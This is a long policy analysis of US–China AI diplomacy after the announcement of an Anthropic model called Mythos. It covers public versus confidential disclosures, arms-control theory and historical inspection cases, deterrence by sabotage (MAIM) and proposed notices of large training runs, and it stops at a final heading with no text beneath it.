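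Officials in Beijing also became more careful about Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced systems. Later that month, Xi Jinping told a conference that AI must always remain under human control. The Business Times reported that officials had talked to Alibaba and other companies about reducing the risks of their models, and that a social-media account linked to state television had proposed releasing future models in tiers according to their power. Mythos may have prompted some of this by showing what a Chinese model would soon be able to do, but the growing strength of Chinese models could just as easily have prompted it.

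Mythos has also been credited with reviving official US–China talks on AI, which had lapsed after one meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article whose author has joined unofficial exchanges between the two countries, notes that a US Treasury official put AI on the agenda of the coming summit 17 days after Mythos was announced. The author calls the evidence fragmentary and also argues from Washington's motives. If Washington reviews its strongest models before release, American firms slow down, so it wants China to slow down too. The author adds that controls on dangerous models would fail if terrorists or criminals could get the same abilities from China.

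Both motives depend on a belief that China would soon have a model comparable to Mythos. Amodei estimated at the time that China was six to twelve months behind. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers take the cynical view that the United States asks for guardrails when its lead is small and prefers pressure when its lead is large. If they are right, an announcement would lead Washington to negotiate only if officials also think the lead will not last.

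Mythos would not have stayed secret for long even if Anthropic had said nothing. Leaked documents had described a new tier of model larger than the company's existing ones, and a dozen large firms were about to use Mythos to repair their software. AI might also have returned to the summit agenda without the announcement, since the two governments had spent the previous year arguing about chips. But the announcement let diplomats discuss a particular model without revealing what their spies had told them, and let defenders in other countries prepare. Singapore's cybersecurity agency, for example, asked the operators of its critical infrastructure to reassess the threat from AI.

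### Whether rivals are already racing flat out

An announcement cannot speed up a rival that is already going as fast as it can. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, used to think that announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. He also thinks the Chinese Communist Party will find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, which stayed secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

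The attitudes of some Chinese engineers support him. In a September blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he expected AI to match his own specialist work within six months to a year, and he mourned the loss. He kept going because he thought other companies' models would advance and end his career anyway, leaving him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was responding to the whole industry, so one more announcement would hardly change his mind.

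But the history of the bomb also counts against Kokotajlo. Soviet spies had reported on the American project for years, but Stalin gave his own scientists only modest support. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, he set up a crash programme under his security chief. His government had known a bomb was coming, but did not work at full speed until everyone could see that it worked. The Americans had not been working at full speed before Sputnik either, since von Braun's team had a suitable rocket but no permission to use it.

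How much an announcement can speed up China depends on what is holding it back. If the main limit is advanced chips, alarm in Beijing will not speed up progress quickly, because chip factories take years to build. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, which suggests that chips were the main limit then. Funding can increase faster. Shen and Baptista write that China's younger developers of large models badly need help from the capital markets, and investors respond to news.

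Political will could be the most important limit on catching up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence and warn against provoking it. They give little evidence for their doubt, but others have noticed the same restraint. In *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, McGee wrote in January 2026 that American companies were promising to spend over $1 trillion on data centres by 2030 in pursuit of superintelligence, while Chinese companies were putting "good enough" AI into factories and hospitals. Transformer also argues that the American story of a race may misrepresent China's priorities, and that repeating it does harm in both countries.

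Both views could be right about different people. Liu and Tang work for companies that already compete about as hard as they can, with American firms and with one another, and Kokotajlo describes them well. The Chinese state, which controls land, electricity, public money and the direction of research, has not committed itself in the same way. Xi's July speech does not read as if he has decided to reach superintelligence first. An American announcement would probably change little in DeepSeek's plans for the next quarter, but it could affect China's next five-year plan.

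Silence would not remove this danger. Triolo thinks that whether Beijing or Washington believes the other is ahead could matter more than which one actually is. He warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where their chips come from, in a way it would not otherwise have considered. Closed development makes such a belief harder to correct.

Announcements also reach companies that don't have spies. Kokotajlo would like AI companies to publish their most important internal measurements, let employees talk about how they use unreleased models and let outside researchers test those models. Critics reply that this would point competitors towards the right research, help them raise money and give them answers to train their own models on, a technique called distillation. American rivals and developers of open models would gain most, because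 China's intelligence services may already have some of the information. Defenders answer that even ten thousand researchers would leak little through distillation if they were closely monitored and could ask only a limited number of questions. The measurements and the employees' accounts are a bigger risk, because limiting questions wouldn't limit what readers learn from them.

### Public announcement or confidential message

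A public announcement reaches legislators, investors and the press at the same time as the rival's officials, and each group reacts differently. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told the publication Transformer that in Washington you can get anything done if you attach the word China to it. When DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shareholders lost money before any government had decided what to do. Strong reactions may force a leader who would have preferred to wait to promise a bigger programme.

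Newspapers also judge a public message by its sender. When Amodei called in September for slower AI development, China Daily said that he and his allies aimed "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It compared their plan for coordination to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The same China Daily article supported the planned talks between the two governments and agreed that some risks need joint management. In private, Chinese officials could have taken up that point without first responding publicly to the rest of Amodei's case.

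Publicity still has advantages. Investors and people in the industry often know roughly what the leading laboratories have, but legislators can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. Only a public warning reaches everyone with software to repair. GeekPark, Founder Park's parent, defended the Mythos announcement by arguing that nobody would build defences against a threat they had not heard of. Outsiders can also check public claims, so a company that exaggerates a model's abilities risks embarrassment when customers test it. A government risks much less by exaggerating in a private note.

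A confidential message reaches only officials, so they can ask questions, doubt the answer or decide to do nothing without looking weak. It can include a model's limits as well as its strengths, though a company selling the model may prefer to leave the limits out. But it has to reach someone who understands it. After the Geneva meeting, Americans complained that the Chinese delegation was mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the discussion never seriously addressed the risks of the most advanced AI. A private note about a model's test results could go to the same kind of officials. It also would not by itself calm engineers and investors, who would keep acting on rumours.

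If a confidential message leaks, it reaches the same audience as a public one and also looks like a secret deal. On 6 May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering regular talks about AI. The next day a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry who would lead its side, and the spokesperson said there was "no information available at this time". The report did little damage because it concerned only talks. If a newspaper printed a private American note saying that a company was close to automating its own research, investors and Congress would react, and some legislators would also accuse the administration of handing secrets to China.

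Beijing has more to fear from leaks than Washington does, because the American government leaks more. Chinese officials should expect what they confide to become public, so they have a reason to confide less. Geopolitechs reports a related worry among Chinese analysts that a later US administration or Congress could use China's concessions as evidence that it had not complied. American officials could use a private admission about a Chinese model against Beijing in the same way.

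Both governments could limit the damage from a leak by writing confidential messages that would do no harm if published. They could describe what a model can and cannot do and who will have it, but leave out how its developer trained it. The two sides could also agree beforehand what each would say if a message leaked. They could send the message a few days before a public announcement, so that the other side's officials have time to think before their own press demands a response. A leak would then reveal the news only a few days early. Nobody gave Beijing such notice before 7 April. The 30-day review window for new American models would now give Washington time to do so.

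## What openness exposes to spying, pressure and attack

A confidential message can hurt its sender even if it never leaks, because the rival government that receives it may learn where to spy, which shortage to exploit or what to bomb. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They point out that two states could agree to whatever outcome an arms race would bring them and save the cost of running it. People usually explain the failure to do so by fear of cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked. Coe and Vaynman ask why states refuse to allow this.

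### How much a state must show and how much it can risk

In their model, one state, the builder, could arm, and the other, the watcher, wants to stop it. In each period, the watcher either makes an offer on the issues they dispute or takes a costly step, such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The builder decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept any offer, then secretly decides whether to invest in weapons. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Both states see a success at once. The watcher detects a failed attempt with probability τ, which is low if it relies on its own spies and satellites and higher if the builder allows monitoring. There are no false alarms.

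Without a deal, the builder arms and stays closed. Both sides know that it is arming, so its secrecy serves only to protect its prospects in a conflict. Under a deal, it stops arming in return for better offers. It will keep its word only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where δ measures how much the states value the future, S is what the two together save by having a deal, and G is how much better off new weapons would make the builder than a collapsed deal would. The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

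Suppose the disputed issues are worth 10 over the whole future, which corresponds to a discount factor (δ) of 0.9. Without a deal, an arms race leaves the watcher with 5.5 and the builder with 4, so a deal saves 0.5. New weapons would raise the builder's payoff from 4 to 8, but investing in them costs 0.1 and works only one time in ten. The watcher must then detect cheating at least 53% of the time for a deal to hold. If it can do that with its own intelligence, the two can make a deal without inspections. If it can detect cheating only 30% of the time, the builder has to help it detect more.

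Helping inspectors may strengthen the watcher in a conflict, which limits how much the watcher can learn before a deal fails. The builder can always shut out the inspectors and start arming, an option worth about 4.3 to it here. A deal must give it at least that much, which leaves at most 5.7 for the watcher. If inspections taught the watcher enough to expect more than 5.7 from a conflict, it would do better to use that knowledge than to keep the deal. The builder would foresee this and refuse.

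The table shows three cases. In each, the watcher starts from 30% detection, and the builder loses in a conflict whatever the watcher gains.

| What ten more points of detection add to the watcher's prospects in a conflict | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection the builder can risk | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 56% | 72% | Yes |
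| 0.15 | 65% | 44% | No |

No degree of openness works in the last row, because the builder would cheat if the watcher saw less than 65% and the watcher would break the deal if it saw more than 44%. The minimum detection needed to deter cheating also rises down the table, because a stronger watcher must get more from the deal, which leaves the builder less to lose by cheating.

The first row supports the claim that if inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state could see everything, so it could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm. A severe trade-off for either state would then prevent an agreement, so the more exposed state effectively has a veto.

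### Inspections that governments refused and accepted

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. It had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Washington therefore wanted inspectors everywhere, including Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places. Meanwhile, the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly read the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons,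 although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Debs and Monteiro think that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group proved this at modest cost when it searched the country after the 2003 invasion. Enough access would therefore have settled the question, but Saddam could hardly have granted that much and felt safe.

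Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 included no inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one from its own sources. Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count, because a government could quickly call up conscripts or convert civil planes. Checking limits on them would have required the kind of close supervision that the Allies had imposed on defeated Germany. Britain refused to accept this at home, largely to hide its own weakness. Its navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop believing the British promise to defend it if it saw how little Britain had.

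In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles and bombers at existing numbers, with inspectors on each other's soil. American analysts thought the Soviets refused mainly because inspectors would also gather targeting information. American officials privately disliked the inspections too, since Soviet inspectors might learn how American warheads were designed. The proposal failed, but in 1972 the two sides signed SALT I, which had no inspections. Satellites had improved by then, and the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could count only the launchers.

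Better satellites may be only part of the explanation. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that in the early 1960s the Soviet space programme and the missile force used the same boosters and launch sites, so a photograph could not show which was which. By 1971 the missiles stood in silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and American analysts could easily tell them apart.

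The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, needed inspectors because the missiles' launchers could move at night. The United States at first demanded access to any missile-related site at any time. Then its officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American stealth and radar plants, and the CIA recommended no inspections. The final treaty allowed each side to watch the gate of one factory. At the Soviet factory, a sensor distinguished a banned missile from a similar permitted one without revealing anything else about the permitted one. A declaration of computing power would also need this sort of check.

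The Soviet leadership had meanwhile changed its mind about the danger of inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev's colleagues concluded that the generals opposed them largely to hide disorder in the armed forces. When the chief of the general staff warned that foreigners inspecting Soviet units in Europe would "see all that shame", the Politburo outvoted him.

Soviet factories probably had similar secrets to protect in 1987 and 1983, so how severe the trade-off looks is partly a political judgement. This makes the theory harder to test, because one can explain almost any failed negotiation by saying the trade-off must have looked severe. Coe and Vaynman guard against this by relying on what officials wrote at the time, but few internal Soviet papers are available.

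Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the obstacle often comes before anyone can design inspections. Both sides must first want a bargain, and today's great powers have had no scare like the Cuban missile crisis to make them want one. Each also worries that if it looks eager, the other will demand concessions elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan or Ukraine. He was writing about nuclear weapons. On AI, the US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks, so at least some willingness exists.

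### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. One factor is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the more a monitor must see. The other factor is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology and how cheaply it spreads, because inspecting a widely used technology reveals many things besides the item under inspection.

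| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Agreements are easiest here. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. States rely on spying or tightly restricted visits. |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology. States accept intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970. This is the "dead zone". |

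Of the 24 technologies in the study, five spent at least part of their history in the dead zone. The only agreement on any of them during that time was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused to limit the Shuttle but struggled to find a way to show that it was harmless. Inspections might have settled the doubts, but the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could pose an unacceptable risk.

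Nuclear plants are equally ambiguous because the same equipment can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But an inspector who visits one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but also saw that the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack them if it could check on their reactors.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and call the challenges of controlling it insurmountable. They expect any sign of a system's military purpose to be buried in its code, and they expect states to refuse to let others inspect that code because so many other systems depend on it.

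This seems right for a finished model because, as with Mythos, a model's skills don't reveal what its owner intends to do with them. The classification is less convincing for AI as a whole. Their study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately leaves out technologies that only improve weapons, such as microprocessors and code-making. AI often resembles those technologies more than a drone, so they classify it by analogy.

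Training the largest models is easier to observe than using them, because it needs a few very large sites. If a rule covers every training run above a certain size, nobody has to determine whether a particular run is military. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 1920s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies might have been able to check such a ban, but it would have cost the economy far too much. Reporting large training runs would cost much less than forbidding them. In this respect large-scale training is closer to nuclear technology than to cyber weapons. However, inspectors in a commercial data centre might also see the business of thousands of customers, a problem that doesn't arise at uranium plants.

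A technology can also move between categories. Satellites entered the dead zone in the 1970s as their uses multiplied, while missiles had just become easier to recognise. If developers learn to spread a large training run over many small sites, or to get the same results with far less compute, outsiders will find training harder to monitor and the case for pessimism will be stronger.

### What AI disclosures could give away

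Some of what a government might disclose about AI is already public, so the added risk varies a great deal.

| Information | What a rival could do with it | What a rival can see already |
|---|---|---|
| Sites of data centres | Choose targets for sabotage or bombing | Most of the largest sites, but rarely which one holds a particular training run |
| Power supply | Work out which failure would stop a site | Roughly how much power a site can use, less about its backups |
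| Number and type of chips | Judge how badly export controls hurt, and where to tighten them | American totals roughly, Chinese totals poorly |
| Security weaknesses | Break in by the same route | Little, except after public incidents |
| Weights and training methods | Copy the model, or search it for flaws | Nearly everything about open weights, little about closed models |

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and "model poisoning" (corrupting a model so that it misbehaves) to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Each form requires different information. An address is enough to target a missile but hardly helps a hacker, who would find it more useful to know which software a laboratory uses and who has access to it. A government could therefore publish a map of its data centres without making cyberattacks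 much easier, but a candid account of an accident could show hackers how to get in even if it left out every address.

Timing may be the most sensitive detail that satellites don't already provide. Suppose Washington told Beijing that a particular site would be training its strongest model from March to June. Someone planning sabotage would then know when an interruption would waste the most work. A notice could leave out the location, but it would then be less reassuring.

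Disclosing chip numbers would expose a country more to pressure than to attack, and China is more exposed than the United States. If Beijing declared fewer advanced chips than Washington had expected, American officials could conclude that export controls were working and keep them. If it declared more, they could conclude that smuggling and foreign rentals had defeated the controls, and tighten them. Either number would help someone in Washington argue for restrictions, so Beijing has much the same reason as interwar Britain to keep its stocks secret. The United States has a similar but smaller problem, because its companies get their best chips from Taiwan, and detailed delivery figures would show how long they could manage without that supply.

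Coe and Vaynman's model probably understates the danger of some disclosures. In the model, a builder that shuts out the inspectors becomes as secure as it was before. In practice, an operator cannot move a data centre after a rival has learned its weak points, and a laboratory cannot take back weights that someone has copied. Anyone deciding whether to disclose such information has to consider how relations might look years later.

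### Threatening a rival's AI projects

One proposal for keeping the peace depends on each side being able to see and damage the other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would try to build a superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and only as a last resort by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states already have the means and the motive to make such threats. They want to make the resulting stand-off stable, and say they are not calling for attacks.

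According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability would require each side to have "sufficient visibility and sabotage capability." A government that cannot see a rival's project cannot threaten it in time, and may attack based on a guess. Disclosure could help, since a rival that knew a project was small would have no reason to attack it.

But the scheme needs the exposure that Coe and Vaynman's builder refuses to accept. Each country would have to let the other see its most valuable laboratories and leave them open to damage. The superpowers agreed to something similar in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that each could still retaliate. In AI, this would conflict with ordinary security, because many measures that keep thieves away from a model's weights also keep saboteurs out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if the leading projects became very resistant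 to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a ballistic missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to mistake. Under MAIM, a state would have to act before the dangerous system existed, based on an estimate of how close its rival was, and estimates of the US–China gap already differ by months. Better information would not necessarily prevent an attack, as Bas and Coe found in their model of nuclear programmes. The threat of sabotage would also give a government good reason to hide its project or build it underground, which would remove the visibility that the threat depends on.

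### Why the weaker side may refuse

China has long resisted openness about its nuclear forces. It publishes no count of its warheads, but says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and would never use them first. Chinese officials argue that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should make cuts first. In 2020 a senior official said China would gladly join talks with the United States and Russia once the United States had reduced its arsenal to China's level.

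Equal military openness can endanger a smaller power more than a larger one. If a country with 1,000 launchers reveals where 90% of them are, 100 remain hidden. A country with 20 launchers that reveals the same share has only two hidden, which might not be enough to deter an attack. Weisiger makes a related point about new nuclear states, whose small forces make it harder to combine monitoring with security.

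This logic applies to AI only in part. Data centres don't deter attack the way missiles do, so losing one would not leave China defenceless. But China would find it harder to replace the chips, because the United States restricts their sale. Because it has fewer chips, it would also lose a larger share of its capacity with each large site. China's political system gives it another reason to object. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and keeps its affairs secret, since visitors may learn about corruption, dissent or the condition of the economy.

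Chinese firms nevertheless publish model weights that American firms keep secret, so Beijing does not treat all information about AI as dangerous. It would probably object least to sharing test results for models already on sale and most to having its chips counted. The Soviet Union was similarly selective. It rejected inspectors on its own territory until the late 1980s but accepted them in Antarctica in 1959, where they could see nothing of its forces elsewhere.

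A refusal is therefore poor evidence of what a government is planning, as the Iraq war showed. An offer can also mislead. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that the Soviets would refuse and that it would gain the moral high ground.

### The American case against any agreement

Some Americans object to AI agreements for the opposite reason, that Beijing would be glad to sign. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in the strongest models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everybody else slows down. Dodge and Hochberg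 add that a country willing to break an agreement learns more from it than one that complies. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access and software instead, and to move as fast as it can.

Coe and Vaynman's model is a partial answer to the sceptics, because in it an intention to cheat does not rule out a deal if the other side would notice the cheating. The sceptics' case therefore depends heavily on their claim that verification is impossible for AI. Their reason is that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote that part of their article.) The example shows how hard it is to monitor what a model does, but it is much weaker evidence about whether outsiders could monitor the construction of a data centre or a very large training run.

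Coe and Vaynman's best historical example is also a problem for their model, which assumes that a state will respond when it detects cheating. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its army after the First World War, and did little about it. If Washington caught Beijing breaking an AI agreement but stayed silent for fear of losing trade or a summit, even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating.

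The sceptics' alternative, cutting China off, gives Chinese developers reason to hide where they get their chips, and the United States would then know less about its rival. It would also have to keep China behind indefinitely, though Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American control of the key supplies will last only five to ten years.

Neither government is proposing the kind of treaty the sceptics fear. Ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi in November 2026, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that the agenda included a hotline for AI incidents, and that the US Treasury Secretary expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely". Comparing test methods exposes far less than letting inspectors into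 a laboratory. The sceptics' point about unequal honesty would still apply, because if the US answered accurately and China did not, only China would learn anything.

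## Notices of large training runs

Washington and Beijing could also warn each other about models that nobody can test yet. In a training-run notice, one government would tell the other that a run above an agreed size is planned, under way or finished. These notices would not limit training or allow inspections. Washington and Moscow have exchanged similar notices about missile tests since 1988.

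The simplest notice would name the developer and give the size of the run in FLOP, the start date, the expected end date and the purpose. For example, a company might report that it will begin a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 1 March, expects to finish at the end of May and plans to produce a general-purpose model. Stating the purpose would usually add little information, because nearly all the largest runs produce general-purpose models. It would matter more for models trained on biological data, which may be dangerous with much less training compute.

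### What the details reveal

The recipient of a notice can use the run's size and dates to estimate how many chips the developer is using, which the sender may not have meant to disclose. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP that lasts 90 days needs about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard training chip, can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. The developer would therefore be using the equivalent of roughly 320,000 H100s. Few sites have that many, so the recipient might also guess the run's location.

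Giving a range instead of an exact size would hide most of this. If the size were given as between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, the same calculation would yield anywhere from 32,000 to 320,000 chips. Without the dates, the recipient couldn't do the calculation at all.

| Choice | What the rival learns | What it could do with that |
|---|---|---|
| Sent before the run | A plan, months before the model exists | Prepare defences, start a bigger run, or time sabotage to waste the most work |
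| Sent during the run | That training has begun and roughly how long is left | The same, with less time |
| Sent after the run | That a model exists, and how large the run really was | Prepare for its release, or try to steal the weights |
| Exact size | Roughly how many chips the developer used and, after release, how well it used them | Adjust export controls, or copy the developer's strategy |
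| Band | The rough scale | Update its estimates, but not much else |
| Government as sender | What the other government is prepared to vouch for | Hold that government responsible for errors |
| Firm as sender | What the firm wants known | Discount it as advertising, or quote it in public |

A notice sent before the run gives the longest warning but is the least reliable, because developers extend, restart and abandon runs. A notice sent at the end can be accurate, but it cannot help anyone interrupt the training. It would still reach Beijing some weeks before most releases, since developers keep refining and testing a model after the main run. It might come too late for a government worried about how a company uses the model internally.

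Governments should probably send the notices. An American company that wrote to a Chinese ministry would soon have to explain itself to Congress, and a Chinese company would be unlikely to write to Washington without permission. But a government can pass on only what its companies tell it. The American framework for testing models 30 days before release is voluntary and starts when training is largely over, so it would not provide early notice.

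### What missile notices have achieved

In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a research rocket launched off Norway for an American nuclear missile. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin within four minutes, and he ordered his missile forces to prepare to launch before the military realised the rocket was harmless, according to *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020). Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

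Launch notices are meant to prevent such mistakes. In an agreement signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (U.S. Department of State) calls for each notice to give the planned date, launch area and impact area. These details can be quite vague, because the sender can describe a submarine's position as a quarter of an ocean and chooses the size of the impact area. A notice is valid for four days, during which the sender can postpone or cancel the launch without telling the other side.

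The United States and the Soviet Union had spent years discussing notices of missile launches as part of larger treaties. In May 1988 the Americans proposed a separate agreement, and the two sides signed it that month. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds no reported disruption since. Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023. When New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, neither side accused the other of stopping the notices. Most of the notices are confidential, so the absence of complaints is the main evidence that the agreement still works.

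More ambitious plans failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock, and to extend the notices to shorter-range missiles and space launches. Disputes over missile defence, money, tax and liability stopped both plans. Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow notices about a real security worry tend to last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail.

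China and Russia signed an agreement in 2009 to notify each other of missile launches. Moscow had pressed for notice of Chinese missile tests, many of which fly towards Russia. Each country must report launches of missiles with a range above 2,000 kilometres, but only in listed directions, which for China run from west through north to north-east. The notice must arrive between 24 hours and 30 days ahead, a second message must follow within 48 hours of the launch, and both sides must keep the information confidential. Each side could leave out one launch during the first five years and can now leave out two a year. In 2020 they extended the agreement to 2030.

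China has no agreement with the United States on giving notice of missile launches. Acton and colleagues proposed one that would also include Russia. Each country would give at least 24 hours' notice of the type and number of missiles, the launch area, the impact area and a launch window of up to seven days, and would confirm the launch afterwards. Maloney (2024), in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China as a Risk Reduction Measure*, suggested a simpler version for missiles with ranges of 2,000 kilometres or more, separate from any discussion of limiting China's arsenal.

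Alberque and colleagues think Beijing may fear that American intelligence would learn from launch notices when to watch. China may also not want to draw attention to how often it tests missiles, since in 2021 it launched more ballistic missiles in tests than the rest of the world combined. But in September 2024 it told the United States and several other countries before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. According to Maloney, the notice came 24 hours ahead, and a Pentagon spokesperson called it "a step in the right direction".

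### Where the comparison with AI fails

The missile agreements suggest that rivals can keep exchanging a small amount of information through years of hostility if the exchange has clear terms and does not depend on a larger bargain. They also show how to make the information vague enough for armed forces to accept. Two notices a year about AI between the United States and China would likewise reveal little.

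But a launch notice describes an event the rival will see anyway. Acton and colleagues say their proposal needs no verification, because Russia and the United States can already detect launches and China is quickly learning to. If Russia failed to announce a launch, the Americans would know within minutes. A training run produces no flash for a satellite to detect, so if the American or Chinese government left one out, it might never face a complaint. To check a notice, the recipient would have to compare it with evidence about the sender's chips and electricity use, which requires some knowledge of how much computing power the sender has.

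The same difference weakens the usual answer to China's fear of spying. Acton and colleagues argue that a launch notice would not help American intelligence much, because early-warning satellites constantly watch for launches and countries already warn ships and aircraft to stay clear. Nobody has a comparable view of training runs, so a notice that one had started could help hackers decide when to look for a way in.

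Allowing exemptions from notice is also riskier for AI training runs than for missile tests. Russia can tolerate two unannounced Chinese missile tests a year because one test rarely changes the balance of power. If Beijing or Washington could leave two training runs a year unannounced, it would presumably choose the two that the other side most wanted to know about.

Notices of training runs are also less urgent than notices of rocket launches. Yeltsin had minutes to decide whether a rocket was an attack, but governments would have longer to assess a training run. A notice would ease the less immediate fear that a rival will suddenly reveal a model much stronger than anyone expected. A delay of a few hours would therefore not matter, but governments also have less reason to treat the notices as essential.

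### Domestic rules a notice could build on

Developers in some places already have to report on large models, or did until recently.

| Rule | Size that triggers it | What developers must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
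| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report when a model is released, with further duties for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

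The European rule comes closest to a training-run notice. Developers must often notify the European Commission before training ends, because they reserve chips in advance and so know how large the run will be. They count all the computing that contributed to the model, including later fine-tuning. The law covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe, so the Commission should be receiving notices from both American and Chinese developers. It must also publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk. Beijing and Washington could adopt the European form, which would mean little extra work for companies that had already filled it in. But the Commission wouldn't receive notice of a model that its developer never meant to offer in Europe, such as one for military use.

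The American order would have given Washington the information it needed to send notices. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting quarterly reports from developers on training runs under way and those planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had made the rule final. The California and New York laws base developers' duties on run size, but neither requires a developer to announce a training run. A notice to Beijing would have to come from the federal government anyway.

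China's published rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, whatever the size of the training run behind it. The Chinese government could probably get figures on training runs by asking, since the leading developers depend on its goodwill. The US government would need either a new law or the voluntary cooperation of competing firms.

### Why the size of a run tells less each year

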